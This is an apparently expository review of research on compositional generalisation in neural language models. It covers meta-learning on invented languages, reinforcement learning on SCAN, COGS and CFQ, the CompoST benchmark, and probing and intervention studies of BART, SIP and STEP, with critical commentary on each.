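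A prompt could still test structural generalisation if its examples left a gap. For instance, the examples could use a newly invented notation and have modifiers only on objects. The model would then have to translate sentences with modified subjects without instructions for dividing them. Mueller and colleagues used prompts with such gaps to test question formation and found that success varied.

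### Learning from many small languages

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) applies this idea to instructions in invented languages, with a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

Each training episode has its own randomly generated grammar, so memorising word meanings from earlier episodes doesn't help. The network receives up to 14 solved examples with a new instruction and has to produce the right output. Training used 100,000 episodes. The network is an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, and its weights stay fixed during testing.

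To compare the network with people, Lake and Baroni taught 25 adults a language in which words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them:

- "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one.
- "dax fep" means red, red, red.
- "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green.
- "dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side.

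A learner then has to work out new combinations. For example, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. People got 80.7% of the new instructions right, and 72.5% of those with longer outputs than the examples. The most systematic of ten trained networks got all the new instructions right when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers instead, it got 82.4% right overall and 77.8% of those with longer outputs.

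Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human mistakes by replacing some of the correct answers in the training episodes with typical human errors, at about the rate at which people made them. This makes the similar success rates less remarkable. The network's ability to learn a new grammar from 14 examples is better evidence, since neither this grammar nor a renamed version of it occurred in training.

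The method gave mixed results on the benchmarks. Lake and Baroni made episodes from the existing training data by swapping the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean LOOK in one episode and WALK in the next. The table shows percentage error rates, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
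| COGS, 18 lexical types | 6.08 | 0.87 |
| SCAN length | – | 100 |
| COGS, 3 structural types | – | 100 |

MLC almost solved the lexical tests but failed completely on length and structure. Swapping words gives a network practice in using known words in new ways, as the lexical tests require, but it never puts a modifier on a subject or nests clauses more deeply. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the training episodes, even if the test items differ from the examples within that task. Their network could handle longer outputs in the invented language, so they suggest that better episodes might help with structure too. But those training episodes already had inputs and outputs of up to eight symbols, so the lengths were probably new only relative to the 14 examples.

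An earlier version, *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019), had the same strengths and also failed on longer outputs. Furrer and colleagues object that such methods need a family of grammars already known to resemble the one under test. Word swapping needs much less such knowledge, but it helps only with words. The choice of practice tasks thus determines the bias in meta-learning, as it does in STEP, where the model practises syntactic transformations. Neither method makes systematicity a property of the architecture. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this, although they present their results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

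Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, changed the training updates instead. Suppose a batch contains "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table". The method finds related training sentences, such as "A sandwich changed", and proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a trial update from the first batch: θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L₁ for the error on that batch and α for the size of the step.
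2. It measures the error L₂ on the related sentences with the trial weights θ′.
3. It makes the real update so as to reduce L₁(θ) + L₂(θ′).

An update that only helps the network memorise the first sentence does little for the second, so the method favours updates that help with both. Conklin and colleagues report significant improvements on SCAN and COGS. *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality* (2022) reimplemented the method and found that the settings of the underlying model substantially affected results, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

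### Rewarding whole answers

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each token of a reference answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers of its own, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

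Their reinforcement learning starts from a fine-tuned model. For each training input the model writes eight answers, and a program compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. They tried two rewards. The binary one is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The composite one gives partial credit:

reward = 0.1 × (share of the correct symbols present) + 0.2 × (share of positions that fit the correct pattern)

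For "jump twice and turn left", the correct output is `JUMP JUMP LTURN`, whose pattern is x₁ x₁ x₂. The wrong output `JUMP LTURN LTURN` contains both symbols, but its pattern is x₁ x₂ x₂, which matches the correct pattern in two of three positions. Its reward is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.23, compared with 0.3 for the correct output. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. GeoQuery consists of human-written questions about geography.

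| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
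| CFQ, MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but mostly by only one to five points. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, since longer training alone has raised scores on COGS before. The two rewards worked about equally well, so partial credit was not essential.

Fu and Liu also let the models answer each test item several times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. On the SCAN length split, the fine-tuned Llama solved 11.0% of items with one attempt and 23.8% with ten. After training with the composite reward, it solved 23.9% and 24.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore made correct answers more likely but hardly increased the number of commands the model could solve. The limit of about 24% is close to the share of the test set without the "around left thrice" pattern, so the models had probably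 not learned that combination under either method.

The COGS scores are not evidence of structural generalisation, because all of them are below the 85.7% that a model could get by solving only the lexical items. The CFQ scores are surprisingly high for fine-tuned models of this size, given that PaLM 8B averaged only 34% on the same splits in 2022. Better pre-training could explain the difference, but so could exposure to CFQ, which had been public for years when these models were trained.

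### Questions built from known parts

For the benchmark *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) generated new questions about facts in DBpedia, a public database, and recorded which parts each question contains. A model has to write a database query for each question. Two training questions might be "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" Together they contain everything needed for a larger question, which adds "and parent of Malia Obama" to the end of the first one.

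Each full question pattern consists of several relations, such as "spouse" or "child". The easy version trains on questions with up to 75% of a pattern's relations, the medium version on up to 50% and the hard version on up to 25%. Every version tests on larger questions. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the answers returned by the model's query match the correct ones. For each method, the table gives the best result among five models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini.

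| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Examples that contain all the needed parts | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning with all the needed parts in the input | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the model does not need to recall how DBpedia names its relations. Even so, no score exceeds 0.57. The fine-tuned model also did worse on larger questions. On the hard version, it was almost perfect on its training questions but scored 0.01 on the largest ones.

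Schmidt and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the assumption that language models work compositionally. The low scores for ordinary prompts are weaker evidence for this conclusion, since the best model scored only 0.51 even on questions with a single relation. The larger questions can also be ambiguous. In the one above, "parent of Malia Obama" could describe either the spouse or the child. Both readings lead to the same person here, but with several such phrases a model could follow a reasonable reading and still score low.

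These last two studies tested only models from 2024, and none were reasoning models, which are trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. The scores therefore don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Reasoning models may divide a problem into steps without the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had to write. Testing them on new grammars with known gaps would show whether they also find the right steps for unfamiliar structures.

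## What probes and interventions show inside the models

An accuracy score does not show how a model arrived at its answers. A model that fails on "The cake on the table burned" may have parsed the sentence incorrectly, or it may have parsed it correctly and been unable to produce the formula. Researchers use probes and interventions to investigate. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the sentence, such as which noun is the subject, from the model's internal vectors. The model's own weights stay frozen during this training. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the vectors, though the model may never use it. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model, for example by switching off a component, and measure the effect on the output, which can show what the model uses.

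### Reading structure off BART's encoder

Yao and Koller wanted to know whether BART fails on COGS because its encoder loses the structure of the sentence or because its decoder cannot use it. They trained two kinds of probe on the encoder's vectors:

- **Phrases.** For every stretch of words in the sentence, the probe predicts whether it is a phrase and, if so, of what type.
- **Semantic roles.** For two given words, the probe predicts whether the second is an argument of the first and in what role. In "Emma slept", for example, Emma is the agent of "slept".

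They trained each probe once on the original COGS training set and once with 60% of the generalisation set added, about 600 sentences of each type. As a control, they replaced BART's vectors with random ones. They tested every probe on the same sentences, and the table shows the percentage in which the probe got every label right.

| Probe | Vectors | Training data | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical types |
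|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | BART | extended | 85 | 80 | 83 | 100 |
| Phrases | random | extended | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Phrases | BART | original | 0 | 0 | 7 | 92 |
| Roles | BART | extended | 82 | 91 | 92 | 100 |
| Roles | random | extended | 25 | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| Roles | BART | original | 0 | 5 | 27 | 94 |

With the extended training data, the probes got 80 to 92% of the structural items right, so BART's vectors contain much of the necessary information. The phrase probe provides better evidence of this because it learned almost nothing about these structures from random vectors. The role probe got 65% of the nested prepositional phrases right even with random vectors, so much of its 92% score on them with BART's vectors comes from what the probe itself learned.

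### Is the decoder at fault?

Yao and Koller conclude that the encoder captures all the necessary information and that the decoder cannot use it to generalise. The results from the probes trained on the original data make this less certain. These probes do not have to generate a formula or determine where it ends, yet they got none of the modified subjects right. If the decoder were the only problem, they should have done better. One possible explanation is that BART's vectors represent modified subjects and modified objects differently, so what a classifier learns about one does not apply to the other. In that case the encoder would be part of the problem. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned too narrow a rule, as a decoder might.

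The probes also test the pre-trained encoder before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the encoder in the parser that fails on COGS, so that encoder may have lost some of the information.

In a second experiment, Yao and Koller gave BART the correct syntax tree as its input in both training and testing. "A rose", for instance, became `(NP (Det a) (N rose))`. BART still scored 8% or below on all three structural types. Training BART on syntax as an additional task raised its overall accuracy by 1.0 point, and using the tree to restrict the encoder's attention lowered it by 6.4 points.

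A lack of syntactic information is therefore not the main problem. But the experiment does not show that the decoder is at fault, because the encoder still has to process the tree, and a tree with a prepositional phrase inside the subject is as new to the encoder as the sentence was.

The best evidence that the decoder causes errors comes from QA-COGS, the version of the task with questions and answers in English. Yao and Koller replaced BART's decoder with two small classifiers that mark where the answer begins and ends in the sentence. Accuracy rose from 59% to 98% on nested clauses and from 69% to 100% on nested prepositional phrases. Both versions started from the same pre-trained encoder, so most of the errors on nesting in this task came from generating the answer. On the harder questions, where the tense or number of a verb determines the answer, the version without a decoder scored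 6% and 0%, lower than ordinary BART. The decoder is evidently a weak point when the output is long, but replacing it does not solve every structural problem.

### Transducer states inside SIP

The objection that a probe may learn the task itself applies less to the analysis of SIP, the model trained on finite-state transducers. Lindemann trained a linear probe on 8,000 transducers, with five strings each, to predict which state the transducer is in before it reads each symbol. For the transducer that deletes leading zeros, the correct answer for the input 0010 is A, A, A, B. The state numbers are largely arbitrary, so the probe could succeed only if the vectors related each symbol to the description of that particular transducer.

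| Method, tested on new transducers | Single states right | Whole sequences right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on SIP | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| Random choice among states that can read the next symbol | 68.9% | 17.8% |
| Probe on the same model before SIP training | 42.9% | 7–8% |

SIP's training examples contain only the final output string, not the sequence of states, so the model learned to track the states without direct supervision.

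Lindemann then froze the probe as well, so that it could not learn anything about the new tasks, and fine-tuned SIP on string pairs from five new transducers, this time without descriptions. After Lindemann matched up the numbering of the states, the probe still identified two of the four states about 99% of the time on the test strings, and the other two 92% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses the mechanism from the practice stage.

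The link between these states and correct answers is only correlational. The model's output was right 98.6% of the time when the probe found the right sequence of states and 89.8% of the time when it did not, but difficult strings could cause errors in both the probe and the model. A more conclusive test would be to intervene on the vectors so that the probe reads state B at the start of 0010, and see whether the model then copies the leading zeros instead of deleting them.

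### STEP's look-up heads

Lindemann, Koller and Titov intervened in STEP, the model pre-trained to transform syntax trees. To carry out a transformation, STEP has to find the right instruction for each word among the vectors that describe the operations. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* traces this lookup to particular attention heads. For example, when head 6 in layer 10 processes the object "cat" in "Mary saw a cat", it attends to the instruction for objects.

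The researchers used 1,000 new sentences to identify these look-up heads. For each head and relation, they considered only the words with that relation where the head put at least half its attention on a single position. If that position held the matching instruction for over 70% of these words, they counted the head as a look-up head for the relation. Many relations have several look-up heads, and adjectives have seven. Most of these heads are in the middle and upper layers, as one would expect if the model must first work out each word's grammatical role.

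A head can attend to an instruction without affecting the output. The researchers therefore masked the heads' attention to the instructions, leaving the rest of their attention intact. For many relations, accuracy fell when they masked the matching heads but hardly changed when they masked random heads or the look-up heads for other relations. Masking had no such effect for `nmod`, the relation between "cake" and "table" in "the cake on the table", so the look-up heads do not explain how STEP handles modified subjects. The STEP paper suggests that more of the network is involved in processing such relations.

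Next, the researchers fine-tuned STEP on ten artificial tasks, each with operations for five relations. The model had to learn the operations from examples, with tunable vectors in place of the instructions. Masking the look-up heads for the relations involved lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, while masking random look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. The tunable vectors also came to resemble the right instructions. When the researchers replaced each vector with the most similar instruction from the practice stage, the resulting instructions matched the true operations with an average F-score of about 77 out of 100.

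These tasks use the same operations as the practice stage, so they are the most favourable case. On three real tasks, the researchers compared the damage from masking all the look-up heads with the damage from masking equally many random heads. Masking the look-up heads did more damage on passivisation and adjective emphasis, the two tasks where STEP had improved on T5. On verb emphasis, where STEP had not improved on T5, the damage was about the same. This fits the idea that STEP helps when fine-tuning can reuse a practised transformation, but a match across three tasks could easily be a coincidence.

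The analysis covers only the encoder, and the STEP paper acknowledges that the decoder's role is much less clear. The analysis also does not include SLOG, where masking the same heads could show whether they cause STEP's low scores on new gap positions.

### Competing rules and tree structure

Interventions can also reveal a rule that a model has learned but does not yet follow. Ahuja and colleagues gave each of the 48 attention heads in a half-trained language model a gate, to isolate the linear and the hierarchical rule within it. They then trained the gates to open or close so as to improve the model's choice of the question's first word, penalising every head that stayed on. For the linear rule, they rewarded good performance on the training data and bad performance on held-out questions.

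They could isolate the linear rule after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical rule after about 9,000. At that point, the whole model still got only 5% of the held-out questions right, so someone judging by accuracy alone would have concluded that it had learned only the linear rule.

Since 48 gates allow about 280 trillion combinations, the search might put together a rule that the model had never learned. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, which uses a similar method, argues that the mask learns little of the task by itself. The controls support this, since the search failed on random networks and could not find the hierarchical rule in models whose training data included questions that only the linear rule fits. The second control is more convincing because it shows that even a trained network does not contain every rule one might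 look for.

Failing to find a rule is weaker evidence than finding one. The search found neither rule in models with one head per layer, although these models got about 70% of the held-out questions right. Their six heads allow only 64 combinations, which may be too few to separate the rules.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found a similar asymmetry in 180 small Transformers trained on strings of brackets. It used familiar strings to look for attention heads that follow the nesting of the brackets. Finding such a head was a good sign that a model would apply the nested rule to unfamiliar strings, but not finding one was only weak evidence that it wouldn't. Of the models with at least one such head, 96% applied the rule to unfamiliar strings, but 32% of all the models that applied it had no such head.

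Murty and colleagues looked at the whole computation instead of single attention heads. They measured how closely a network that combines words along a tree can approximate what a Transformer does with a sentence. Networks of intermediate depth scored highest on this measure of tree structure. The method also produces the best-fitting tree, which they compared with the correct one. Weight size and attention concentration did not identify the depth that generalised best. Both grew in all the models and were greatest in the shallowest ones, which never learned the hierarchical rule.

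The best-fitting trees were close to the correct syntax in every model, so, as with BART, the right structure could be recovered even from models that failed on the held-out sentences. The successful models' computation followed the tree more closely than that of the other models. This is a correlation across a few network depths, and depth could affect tree structure and accuracy separately.

### Homomorphism error as a training signal

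One way to go beyond such a correlation is to train a model to improve the measure and see whether accuracy improves too. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, did this with a measure called homomorphism error. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations, like the mapping from expressions to meanings in the formula behind LeAR. For a network, the error is:

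HE = average of d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

Here Φ gives the network's vector for an expression, ∘ joins two expressions, ⋆ is a learned operation on vectors, and d is the distance between the two resulting vectors. When the error is low, one can compute a phrase's vector from the vectors for its parts.

An and Du trained small Transformers on SCAN-like commands with up to two actions and tested them on commands with five to twelve, which is mainly a test of length. They also inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. As the number of these words rose, the error on phrases such as "jump twice" went from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the results explains 73% of the variation in accuracy. But accuracy varied by only five percentage points, and the meaningless words may have raised the error and lowered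 accuracy independently.

The training experiment is a stronger test. An and Du added the homomorphism error to the training loss, which lowered the error and raised accuracy over five random starting points. The extra term probably helped, since a gain this consistent would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.023).

The term probably did not help by making the vectors more compositional. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and a small network has to predict this average from those same two vectors. It could learn to average any two vectors, whether or not the model had combined their meanings. The term may instead have worked as a general restraint on the network, for example by keeping its vectors small, which also reduces the error. Applying the same term to pairs of unrelated words would show whether composition contributes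 to the gain.
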